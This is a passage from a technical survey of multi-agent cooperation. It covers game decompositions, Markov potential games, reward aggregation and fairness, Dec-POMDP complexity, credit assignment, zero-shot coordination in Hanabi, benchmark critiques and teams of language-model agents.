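| Only the row agent defects | 1.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that defects loses 0.5 in the team part and gains 1.5 in the zero-sum part, for a net gain of 1. If both defect, their gains in the zero-sum part cancel and the losses in the team part remain. In the Battle of the Sexes, the team part is worth 1.5 for meeting at either place, and the zero-sum part moves 0.5 to the person who preferred that place. In Matching Pennies, the team part is 0 for every outcome.

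The team part is half the sum, so a modeller who gives both agents the summed reward keeps the team part and discards the zero-sum part. The computer scientist Adam Kalai and the game theorist Ehud Kalai used both parts in a theory of how two agents should cooperate when they can pay each other. The agents choose the joint action that is best in the team part, and the zero-sum part, played as a separate game, determines who pays whom. In the Battle of the Sexes, the two people meet at one of the two places, and the one who prefers that place pays the other 0.5, leaving each with 1.5.

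Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, split games by incentives instead. Picture each outcome of a game as a point, and draw a line between two outcomes if one agent can move the game from one to the other by changing its action. Label each line with that agent's gain. The labels form a flow, like water moving between points, and every finite game is the sum of three components with different flows:

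- In the potential component, the flow runs uphill on some function $\Phi$, so the gains around any closed loop add up to zero.
- In the harmonic component, the flow circulates, and as much enters each point as leaves it. Matching Pennies and rock-paper-scissors have only this kind of flow.
- In the nonstrategic component, there is no flow. Each agent's payoff depends only on what the others do.

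A game is a potential game exactly when its harmonic component is zero. Every potential game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. A game with no potential component almost never has one, but it always has an equilibrium in which every agent picks each of its actions with equal probability.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has no harmonic component. Its potential component pays an agent 0.5 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. Its nonstrategic component pays an agent 2.5 if the other cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects. If a modeller deletes the nonstrategic component, both agents still defect for the same reasons, but mutual defection is now the best outcome for both. The dilemma therefore comes from the nonstrategic component, even though that component doesn't affect behaviour. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that, in any game, changing only the nonstrategic component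 can make the pure-strategy equilibria exactly the Pareto-optimal outcomes. So knowing every agent's individual incentives is not enough to tell whether an equilibrium is good or bad for the agents in it.

The harmonic component of a game measures how far the agents' gains are from fitting one function exactly. Candogan and colleagues describe it as the conflict between the players' interests, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has conflicting interests and no harmonic component, and a difference in units is enough to produce a harmonic component without any conflict. Suppose two drivers each choose one of two roads. If they choose the same road, the first loses 3 and the second loses 1; otherwise neither loses anything. The first driver's payoffs are always three times the second's, so their interests never conflict. Yet no single function can match both drivers' gains from switching roads, so the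 game has no exact potential. In the potential component, each driver loses 2 when they share a road. In the harmonic component, the first driver loses another 1 and the second gains 1 when they share, so the first tries to avoid the second while the second tries to follow, as in Matching Pennies.

A weighted potential solves the drivers' problem by allowing a different positive scale for each agent. An ordinal potential is even less restrictive. It must rise exactly when an agent gains by changing its own action, but the amounts need not match. Matching Pennies has neither, because no function can rise at every step of the loop above.

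Exact potentials are rare among games with arbitrary payoffs. A game with two agents and $h$ actions each has $2h^2$ payoffs, and its harmonic component has $(h-1)^2$ dimensions. The game has an exact potential only if this component is zero, which imposes one condition when each agent has two actions and 81 when each has ten. Potential games are still useful for analyzing games close to them. Candogan and colleagues show that any equilibrium of the closest potential game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, where the most an agent can gain by deviating is proportional to the distance between the games. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the decomposition to score how much of a game's flow comes from a potential, and the score is zero exactly when the game is harmonic.

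### Potentials in games that run over time

In a stochastic game, agents choose policies, so a potential has to record changes in value. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call a stochastic game a Markov potential game if there is a function $\Phi_s$ of the joint policy, for each starting state $s$, such that

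$$\Phi_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) = V_i^{(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})}(s)$$

for every agent and every change in its policy alone. An MMDP is the simplest case, with the shared value as the potential.

A game with several states can lack a potential even if the immediate rewards in each state form a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues show this with a two-state example. In the first state, agent A receives 2 and agent B receives 0, whatever they do. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Each state is trivially a potential game because actions don't affect the immediate reward. But actions do determine the next state: each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state stays the same if they match and changes if they differ. In the first state, A therefore wants to match and B wants to differ, as in Matching Pennies. Every Markov potential game has an equilibrium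 in which no agent randomises. This game has no such equilibrium, so it is not a Markov potential game.

The example also refutes Garrido-Merchán's claim that a game is a Markov potential game whenever each agent's reward is a shared reward plus a term that depends only on the state and the agent's own action. The rewards in the example have this form, with a shared reward of zero.

A second example from Leonardos and colleagues shows an obstacle other than conflict over the next state. Two agents play a version of the Battle of the Sexes in one state and remain there only if both choose their first action; otherwise they move permanently to another state. The one-shot game has a potential, and each agent's reward is that potential plus a term that depends only on the other agent's action. Over time, however, an agent's own policy affects how long the pair stays, and so how often it collects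 that term. The multi-state game therefore has no exact potential, although Leonardos and colleagues report that it still has an ordinal one.

Their two sufficient conditions follow from this diagnosis. If every state is a potential game, so is the whole game if either the agents' actions do not affect the transitions or no agent can change the discounted total of its own leftover terms by changing its policy. A shared reward meets the second condition because its leftover terms are all zero.

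A Markov potential game can even contain a zero-sum state. Suppose two agents play Matching Pennies, and at the next step each receives what the other just received, divided by the discount factor. The winner gets 1 and then loses an amount worth 1 after discounting, while the loser gets −1 and then gains that same amount. Each agent's discounted total is 0 whoever wins, so they have no conflict over the outcome. The rewards in one state can therefore suggest a conflict that the whole process does not contain, or fail to show one that it does.

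Markov potential games are attractive because agents can learn in them with a convergence guarantee, without anyone coordinating them or combining their rewards. In a method called independent policy gradient, each agent repeatedly adjusts its own policy in the direction that most increases its own value. Leonardos and colleagues prove that agents using this method in a Markov potential game reach a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating, in a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. If the agents must estimate the directions from samples, the bound grows to $1/\epsilon^6$.

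But the theorem guarantees only that the agents reach an equilibrium, which may be bad for all of them. When the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated forever in a single state and policies depend only on that state, the transitions do not depend on the actions. This makes it a Markov potential game, so the theorem guarantees that the agents learn to defect. If the state also records the previous moves, an agent can use tit-for-tat. The actions then affect the next state, so the simple condition that ensured a potential no longer holds.

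*Integrated cooperation and competition in multi-agent decision-making* (Wray, Kumar and Zilberstein, 2018) defines an ordinal potential over joint policies for agents with private observations. The model has both a group reward and individual rewards, and Wray et al. remark that the potential is a kind of collective objective that probably differs from the group reward. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an extreme case. If the group reward is the sum of the individual rewards, the potential increases as the group reward decreases.

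### The case for a weighted sum

A potential describes what self-interested agents do. Someone who wants to decide what a group should do needs a different argument, and the best-known one leads back to sums. Give each agent a weight $w_i$. If the agents share a discount factor, a horizon and an initial belief, then

$$\sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \,\Big|\, b_0, \pi\Big].$$

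A planner who wants to maximize a weighted sum of values can therefore use $\sum_i w_i R_i$ as the shared reward of a Dec-POMDP without losing anything. We still need to show that the planner should want a weighted sum.

John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem shows that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant, if three premises hold. First, each person's preferences between risky options satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so the person acts as if maximising a probability-weighted average of utilities. Second, the group's preferences satisfy the same axioms. Third, the group respects unanimity, meaning it is indifferent between two options if everyone is, and prefers one if at least one person does and nobody prefers the other. The theorem assumes that the options have known probabilities, so everyone agrees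 on how likely each result is.

The conclusion rules out every other way of trading one person's utility against another's. Because the third premise is hard to reject, anyone who wants a different formula has to give up the expected-utility axioms, either for the people or for the group.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and changing them can change which joint policy is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let the row agent's weight be $w$ and the column agent's $1-w$. The weighted sum is 2 if both agents cooperate and $3w$ if only the row agent defects. If $w$ is above 2/3, the best joint policy is for the row agent to defect while the column agent cooperates and gets nothing. If $w$ is below 1/3, the roles are reversed. Mutual defection is never optimal, because mutual cooperation gives both agents more.

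The agents' preferences don't determine the right weights either. Multiplying all of one agent's rewards by 10 doesn't change its preferences. But in the Battle of the Sexes, doing this to the agent that prefers A changes the unweighted sums from a tie to 21 for meeting at A and 12 for meeting at B. Adding rewards "equally" therefore presupposes a common unit for different agents' rewards. If a team has one owner, the owner can provide that unit, but if the agents have different owners, somebody has to choose it, and the owners have reason to disagree.

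The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agents will comply. Even if both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma accept equal weights as fair, an agent that maximises its own payoff will still defect, because defecting gains it 1. A later section covers agents that give some weight to the other's reward but more to their own.

### When the people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumes that everyone in the group assigns the same probabilities. Critch and Russell found that fixed weights fail when a machine acts for people who start with different beliefs, and a small example shows why.

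Suppose a machine will choose the venue for the two people in the Battle of the Sexes after seeing tomorrow's weather, which doesn't affect how much either person enjoys the venue. The person who prefers A thinks the probability of sun is 0.8, and the person who prefers B thinks it is 0.2. If the machine tosses a coin, each expects a reward of 1.5. If it instead chooses A when it is sunny and B when it rains, the first person expects $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$, and so does the second, who thinks the probability of rain is 0.8. Both prefer this policy to the coin toss because it is in effect a bet that each expects to win.

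No fixed weights make the bet the uniquely best policy. If the first person's weight is above one half, the machine should choose A in any weather, and if it is below one half, B. At exactly one half the venues tie. To carry out the bet for a reason, the machine has to change the weights once it sees the weather. Under Critch and Russell's rule, after seeing history $h$ it maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\, P_i(h)\, \mathbb{E}_i[\text{future rewards of person } i \mid h],$$

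where $P_i(h)$ is the probability that person $i$'s beliefs gave to $h$, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ uses the same beliefs. Starting from equal weights, sunshine changes them to 0.8 and 0.2 and rain to 0.2 and 0.8, so the machine picks A in the sun and B in the rain.

A modeller can still write this as a single reward function. The model needs one initial belief, say a probability of 0.5 for sunshine, and a reward with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 when it is sunny and 0.2 and 0.8 when it rains. Maximising that reward reproduces the bet. However, the weights reflect what each person believed about the weather, not how much either of them enjoys the evening. If they disagree about something the machine never observes directly, the state has to include that too.

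### Equal shares

Some people also want a group to share things fairly, but a fixed weighted sum cannot express even a simple preference for fairness. Suppose a planner gives away one indivisible good in each of two rounds. Whoever receives a good gets a reward of 1, and rewards are not discounted.

| Recipients | Totals | Weighted sum | Smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 both times | 2, 0 | $2w_1$ | 0 |
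| One each | 1, 1 | $w_1 + w_2$ | 1 |
| Agent 2 both times | 0, 2 | $2w_2$ | 0 |

A planner who wants equal shares strictly prefers one each. A weighted sum can't represent this preference, because $w_1 + w_2$ is halfway between $2w_1$ and $2w_2$ and so can never be larger than both. The planner gives everything to one agent if the weights are unequal, and all the allocations tie if they are equal. Measuring welfare by the smaller total, or by the product of the totals, picks out equal shares. Both measures are non-linear and count an extra unit for more when it goes to the agent who has less.

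Part of the difficulty is that in the second round the good should go to whoever went without in the first, and a weighted sum of the current rewards ignores who that was. If the state records the first recipient, the modeller can write a shared reward that equals 1 in the second round when the other agent gets the good. This works, and a Dec-POMDP can include it, but the reward is now based on the modeller's judgement of which allocation is fair and no longer combines what the two agents receive.

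Memory doesn't help a shared reward represent fairness in agents' chances of getting a good. Suppose two agents want one good, and there is only one round. Many people would toss a coin, which gives each agent an expected reward of 0.5, and would think this strictly better than handing the good to either. A shared reward assigns a number to each agent getting the good, and the coin toss is worth the average of the two numbers, which cannot exceed the larger. For the same reason, every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy without randomisation. A modeller could list "toss the coin" as a separate action and reward it directly, but that again means deciding in advance that the toss is better.

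The economist Peter Diamond raised this case against Harsanyi in 1967. Strictly preferring the coin toss violates the expected-utility axioms for the group, so Diamond concluded that the second premise is too strong. Harsanyi replied that decisions on behalf of others should meet at least the same standard of rationality as decisions for oneself. Preferring the toss also creates a practical problem. Once the coin has landed, the planner has the same reason to toss again, and will never give the good to anyone unless the planner also takes into account that both agents have already had their chance.

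## What stays hard when every agent wants the same thing

A shared reward leaves something out only when the problem involves more than one interest. If a company owns every robot in a warehouse and cares only about how fast parcels move, one reward describes the problem in full. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) lists warehouses, search and rescue, air traffic management and supply chains among the applications that fully cooperative models fit naturally. In some of these cases, the fit depends on ownership. The model suits a supply chain that one firm runs from end to end, but not one in which each firm keeps its own profits.

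The other part of the defence is that agents with identical interests can still fail badly. Amato mostly leaves out harmful cooperation between AI systems. But he describes coordination failure among agents that share a goal as a core problem of multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn their policies from experience.

### What private information costs

The two-rescuer example shows how private information can lower the reward even when nothing else is wrong. Let $p$ be the negative reward for splitting up. The value is $6 + 0.32\,p$ if both rescuers follow their signals, and 0 if both always enter the same door. Following the signals is therefore better when $p$ is above −18.75. For example, it is better at $p = -2$, where its value is 5.36, but not at $p = -20$.

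A planner who sees both signals gets an expected reward of 6 whether $p = -2$ or $p = -20$. The signals agree with probability 0.68, and the planner then sends both rescuers through the door they indicate, which contributes $6.4 - 0.4 = 6$. When the signals disagree, they cancel out, and the planner sends both rescuers through the same door for an expected reward of 0. The penalty never applies because the planner never splits them up. Private information lowers the team's expected reward by 0.64 when $p = -2$ and by all 6 when $p = -20$. In the second case, the team does no better than it would without signals, even though each signal is right 80% of the time.

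The rescuers can't simply carry out the planner's rule, because "if the signals disagree, both go left" requires a rescuer who receives the signal "right" to know the other's signal. The planner can use 256 deterministic rules, because each of the four pairs of signals can lead to any of four pairs of doors. Rescuers acting separately can use only 16 of those rules.

A single message would close the gap. If rescuer 1 reports its signal and both follow it, they are right with probability 0.8 and never split up, for a value of $8 - 2 = 6$. The message is worth up to 0.64 when $p = -2$ and up to 6 when $p = -20$. Amato notes more generally that if communication has no penalty, delay or noise, agents should share every observation at every step, which turns the problem into a POMDP for one controller. Real messages use resources and have limits. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized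 Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. One reason to expect this is that a large enough penalty for sending messages brings back the original problem.

### Why planning is so hard

Sixteen joint policies are easy to compare, but the number grows very fast with the horizon. Suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations per step. Over $\mathcal{H}$ steps, an agent can face $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{\mathcal{H}-1} = 2^{\mathcal{H}} - 1$ different histories. A policy assigns an action to each history, so each agent has $2^{2^{\mathcal{H}}-1}$ policies. That is 128 policies for three steps, about two billion for five and about $10^{308}$ for ten. Two agents have the square of that number of joint policies.

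Counting these policies doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because a clever algorithm might skip most of them. Bernstein and colleagues proved that solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so Dec-POMDPs have none either. MDPs do have a polynomial-time algorithm. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and nobody has proved that they lack one.

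The easy half of the proof shows that a computer can write down an exponentially long joint policy and calculate its value. The other half encodes a tiling puzzle as a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of tile types can fill a board with exponentially many squares, under rules about which types may be neighbours. In the Dec-POMDP, each of two agents sees the position of one square and names a tile for it. They lose reward if they give the same square different tiles or give neighbouring squares tiles that break the rules. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding a loss only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole board. Finding an optimal joint policy therefore means solving the puzzle. A single agent that knew both squares and named both tiles would need only a pair of tiles that satisfied the rules for those two squares.

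The problem is hard because information is divided among the agents, not just because the state is hidden. Bernstein and colleagues also proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for three or more agents who would know the state exactly if they pooled their observations. Giving the agents separate rewards changes the complexity again, as a later section explains.

NEXP-completeness describes the worst case, and many problems have structure that makes them easier. Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes of problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time. The difficulty depends on whether the agents affect one another's transitions and observations, and on whether the task is to reach a goal. The Mars rovers have some of this structure because they drive and take measurements without affecting each other.

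### Treating the team as one agent

A team with private information can still be treated as a single decision-maker without changing the best achievable value, if that decision-maker chooses rules for how each agent acts on its private information instead of choosing the actions directly.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who knows only what all the agents know. At each step:

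1. The coordinator looks at the common information and forms a belief about the state and the agents' private information.
2. It gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule from that agent's private information to an action.
3. Each agent looks up its own private information in the prescription and takes the action it finds there.

The coordinator faces a POMDP whose actions are lists of prescriptions. Every agent has the common information and can work out what the coordinator would choose, so the coordinator doesn't have to exist.

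Suppose $p$ is −2 and, before their signals arrive, both rescuers hear a radio report that makes the left door 90% likely. "Follow your signal" is still worth 5.36, but "go left whatever your signal" is now worth $9 - 1 = 8$, so the coordinator prescribes going left. Without the report, the coordinator has no shared observation to use and must compare the same sixteen joint policies as before.

The difficulty with this method is the number of possible prescriptions. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) includes among the earlier applications of the approach the case where agents share everything one step late. Only the latest observation is private in that case, so with two actions and two observations, each agent has four possible prescriptions at every step. If the agents never share anything, the whole history is private, and by the tenth step each agent has $2^{512}$ possible prescriptions.

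A second construction, the occupancy state, does not need common information. Dibangoye and colleagues introduced it in 2016, and *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) defines it as a probability for every combination of hidden state and joint history. Just before the rescuers act, it has eight entries. The entries for a victim on the left are 0.32 when both signals are "left", 0.08 for each of the two mixed pairs, and 0.02 when both are "right". The entries for the right-hand door mirror these. Any pair of rules for the rescuers determines the joint action for each entry, and adding up the rewards, weighted by these probabilities, gives the pair's value.

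In a longer task, the planner's rules for one step determine the next occupancy state exactly, because the occupancy state already includes the probabilities. Garrido-Merchán therefore calls the result a deterministic MDP and the reduction exact. The agents cannot observe the occupancy state during the task, but they don't need to, because the planner chooses their rules beforehand.

This representation also grows quickly. With two agents and two possible observations each, ten steps produce over a million joint observation histories, and the planner still has to choose rules for every agent at once. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) simplifies that choice by selecting the agents' rules one at a time, without losing the optimum. For the rescuers, this replaces one choice among sixteen pairs of rules with two successive choices among four rules each.

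Neither reduction makes the general problem easy, because an exact reduction preserves the difficulty along with the solution. Both also require the planner to know the transition and observation probabilities. Garrido-Merchán points out that the occupancy-state reduction is therefore a planning tool that can be used for learning only with further assumptions.

### Settling for too little

Agents can do badly even when there is no hidden state and nothing to remember. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed this in 1998 with the penalty game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the payoff shown. They left the penalty as a variable, which is set to −100 here.

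| Penalty game | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| **Y** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Z** | −100 | 0 | 10 |

The best joint actions are for both agents to choose X or both to choose Z. Both choosing Y is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone gets 0 instead of 2. To do better, the agents would have to switch together.

Learning favors this equilibrium. If one agent starts by choosing actions uniformly at random, its partner receives an average of $(10 + 0 - 100)/3 = -30$ for X, the same for Z, and 2/3 for Y. The partner therefore learns to play Y, which makes Y the first agent's best response too. This happens whenever the penalty is worse than −8. Even an agent that knows the whole table can have reason to choose Y. If it expects its partner to play X 50% of the time, Y 45% and Z 5%, its expected reward is $5 - 5 = 0$ for X and 0.9 for Y.

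A central controller would choose X for both. Agents that know the whole table can do the same if they agree on a convention beforehand, such as choosing whichever of the best joint actions comes first alphabetically.

The danger remains when agents take turns learning, as in the methods Amato describes, where each agent improves its policy while the others' stay fixed. With a fully observed state, some of these methods guarantee that the team's value never falls and that the team ends at a Nash equilibrium, but not that the equilibrium is the best one. In the penalty game, the team may end with both agents choosing Y.

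### Working out who earned the reward

Because every agent receives the same reward, an agent can't tell from the reward whether its own action helped. This is the credit assignment problem. Suppose each of ten robots delivers a parcel with probability one half, and the shared reward is the number of parcels delivered. A robot's own success adds 1, but the number delivered by the other nine has a standard deviation of 1.5. With a hundred robots, that standard deviation is about 5. The number of trials a robot needs to detect its own effect grows roughly in proportion to team size.

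The difference rewards described in the previous section deal with this by subtracting what the team would have earned without the agent's contribution from what it actually earned. Most current methods instead use centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, but the finished policies use only local histories.

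One family of these methods learns a separate score for each agent's actions and combines the scores into an estimate of the team's value. In value decomposition networks (VDN), the estimate is the sum of the scores, so the total is highest when each agent maximises its own score. This works if the agents' contributions add up, but in the penalty game they don't. If VDN is trained on all nine joint actions equally often, each agent's scores follow the averages above, and both agents choose Y.

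A more flexible method, QMIX, lets the estimate be any function that never falls when an agent's score rises. This still assumes that an agent's best action doesn't depend on what the others do at the same moment. The assumption fails in the penalty game, where X is the best reply to X and the worst reply to Z.

Language models can also divide the credit. Amato reports work by Nagpal and colleagues (2025), who give a frozen language model a description of the task and a record of an episode, and ask it to score each agent at each step. The agents then learn from these scores instead of the shared reward. This method outperformed QMIX and two other standard methods on foraging tasks, warehouse tasks and a new benchmark. Although the agents receive different rewards, the rewards are meant to teach them to pursue the same goal.

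### Partners who have never met

Everything so far assumes that the agents plan or train together. Suppose instead that two laboratories each train a pair of rescuers for $p = -20$, and one rescuer from each pair is sent on a mission together. Always going left and always going right are both optimal policies. If one laboratory's pair learned to go left and the other's learned to go right, the mixed pair always splits up and gets −20, although each rescuer is following an optimal policy.

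Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. They compare a pair's score with its training partner, called self-play, with its score in cross-play, where agents come from different training runs. If two runs produce the joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the cross-play score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(V^{(\pi_1, \pi_2')} + V^{(\pi_1', \pi_2)}\Big).$$

If each training run is equally likely to settle on left or right, the rescuers score 0 in self-play and −10 on average in cross-play. Rescuers who follow their signals score −0.4 in both. The best policy for a team that trains together is a poor choice for agents that trained separately, and the usual Dec-POMDP objective doesn't measure this difference.

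*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) changes the training objective to remove arbitrary choices. The new objective relabels the game separately for each agent in every training episode, using only relabellings that leave the problem unchanged, such as swapping left and right. "Always go left" then leads to a split half the time and scores −10, while following the signal still scores −0.4. Training therefore selects following the signal, which a stranger could also arrive at.

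The standard test is Hanabi, a card game in which players share a score of up to 25 and see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another limited hints about colours and ranks. Agents that train together readily invent private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play its leftmost card, a code that a partner from another training run has no way of knowing.

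*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) goes further than relabelling by making each agent interpret past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy, so it can't treat them as signals in a private code. The table shows average scores in three-player Hanabi, including games with Clone Bot, an agent trained to imitate human players.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
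|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-Belief Learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Off-Belief Learning scores about 3.5 points lower in self-play and about 3 points higher in cross-play. It gains less than 1 point when paired with the imitation of human players, so playing with people requires more than compatibility with other runs of the same algorithm.

*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) gets similar compatibility from a simpler change. Agents receive an unusually large bonus for acting unpredictably during training, which discourages them from committing to an arbitrary code. After training, they always take their most probable action. In Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked, self-play and cross-play scores were high and almost equal. But in Yokai, another cooperative card game, a bonus large enough to make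 every run reach the same policy produced an extremely poor one.

Removing conventions can also leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. Agents that train together can agree on "always green". Other-Play rules out such agreements, and without any other signal its agents match only one time in five. The paper's method shows each agent which part of the image its partner's network is attending to, and trains both to converge on the same object. It had the highest cross-play scores in the card game and in two larger benchmarks, but it needs partners that expose this internal signal, which is a demanding requirement for unfamiliar agents.

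Cross-play tests may be too easy, because the training runs usually differ only in their random seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) instead pairs Other-Play agents whose implementations differ, for example in network architecture. Implementations from two independent laboratories would probably differ at least that much.

### What the benchmarks test

The worst-case results show that coordination under private information can be very hard, but two recent studies suggest that many of the problems researchers use to test their algorithms are not hard in this way.

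*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions. The shared reward measures how accurate the predictions are. Each agent sees its two neighbours' previous actions, and some versions also have a memory, but blind versions see nothing.

| Agents | All four learn together | Two replaced by fixed partners |
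|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory network, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents do almost as well as the others because agents can become predictable by settling into fixed patterns of action. Every version loses 49% to 58% of its score when two of the four agents are replaced by partners with their own fixed cycles. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since the partners start each episode at a random point in their cycles. But when Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside such partners from the start, those with memory learned to predict the partners, those without memory did worse, and the blind ones failed, which shows that the same networks could learn to use their observations once the task required it.

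*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) extended the inquiry to 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. The study compared agents with and without memory, and measured whether one agent's private information improved predictions of a second agent's actions based on the second agent's own history.

| Benchmark | Memory raises the score | Teammate's information helps predict actions |
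|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving and signalling) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps (combat) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, revised maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (robot limbs) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked, revised | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Memory raised the score in 16 scenarios, or 43%. That figure slightly overstates the case against the benchmarks, because the five original Overcooked scenarios are fully observable and memory shouldn't help there. Without them, the share is half. But an advantage from memory doesn't prove that agents are reasoning about hidden information. They could be using it to keep track of time, since earlier work had found that agents could win many of the original StarCraft maps, on which SMAX is based, by following a timetable.

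The Hanabi result shows why these tests can't establish what a task requires. A good Hanabi player should gain from remembering which hints a partner gave and when. Tessera and colleagues attribute the absence of that gain to their two training algorithms, which failed to use memory, and they caution that a stronger algorithm might give a different result. Their tests show what current methods learn from a benchmark, which is still enough to undermine the inference that a high-scoring agent is skilled at coordinating under private information.

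There is a related doubt about progress. Much of the field compares algorithms on StarCraft and football, where the team plays against scripted opponents. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that many algorithms with leading results in those games may do worse than standard older methods on tasks without opponents, such as foraging, box-pushing and warehouse work, so the two kinds of task evidently require different skills.

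### Teams of language models

Amato reviews mixed evidence on whether language models' general knowledge, including their understanding of written rules, makes coordination easier. Agashe and colleagues (2025) tested models without further training. On Overcooked, which is fully observable, the models were competitive with agents trained for the game, and changing partners didn't seem to hurt their performance. On Hanabi, where private information matters, they reached about half the score of the strongest methods. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models in a kitchen where each agent could reach only some of the equipment and only one knew the recipe. The models answered requests for help more reliably than they made them, perhaps because asking requires working out what a teammate knows or can do.

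Larger systems show similar failures even when their agents have no conflict of interest. Cemri and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,642 records from seven systems of language-model agents and reported failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. Agents repeated finished work, lost track of earlier exchanges or failed to notice that a task was over. The largest share of failures came from how the designers organised the system, not from the underlying models.

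Several groups now train teams of language models on one reward. Amato describes two papers by Liu and colleagues (2026) that treat the collaboration as a Dec-POMDP. A prompt is an observation, a complete response is an action, and the limit on the number of turns is the horizon. Each model keeps its own record of the dialogue. Their first method, MAGRPO, samples a group of responses, scores each by the joint reward that follows, and makes the models more likely to give responses that beat the group's average. The resulting estimates are correct on average but noisy, which is an instance of the credit assignment problem. The second paper therefore adds a critic, a network that learns to predict the team's future reward. The critic made little difference on short tasks with frequent rewards, but on long tasks with rare rewards, a critic given every model's history during training did considerably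 better than the alternatives.

Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, use a joint reward that combines quality, speed and coordination overhead. They report that their team works three times as fast as a single agent and that its code passes 74.6% of tests. Since the joint reward rewards speed directly, the speedup shows that training achieved its aim, while the test pass rate is better evidence of the quality of the work.

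*MAPoRL* (2025) gives a reason to train the models together instead of one at a time. In its simplified account, each model decides at every turn whether to collaborate or work alone, and each receives a reward of 1 once their total collaborative effort passes a threshold that depends on the question. If the threshold is high, a model that learns to collaborate while its partners keep working alone may never receive the reward, like a hunter who goes after a stag while the other hunts hare.

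## What cooperation research cannot study with a shared reward

The coordination failures described so far happen between agents that want the same thing. AI systems will also deal with one another on behalf of people and companies that want different things, and cooperation research has to cover this too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) defines the field as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It names four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. A shared-reward model can represent only part of each.

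### Understanding

Understanding another agent, in this sense, means predicting its behaviour and taking account of the beliefs and preferences behind it. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers who each choose to work on either problem C or problem D.

| Choosing a problem | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

The column researcher does better with C whatever the row researcher does. The row researcher is happy with either problem but wants to work on it together. If the row researcher knows the column researcher's preferences, both choose C and get 1. Without that knowledge, the row researcher does better to choose D whenever they think the probability of the column researcher choosing C is below about 52%. The column researcher still chooses C, so the row researcher gets 0 and the column researcher gets 0.5.

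In a standard Dec-POMDP, all agents share a reward function and know it, so no agent has to work out what the others want or whether their aims conflict with its own. An agent may still not know what its partners have observed, or which of several equally good policies they will follow. For example, a driver who sees another car edging into the lane may wonder whether the other driver hasn't noticed them or is pushing in. If both drivers have the same reward, only the first explanation is possible.

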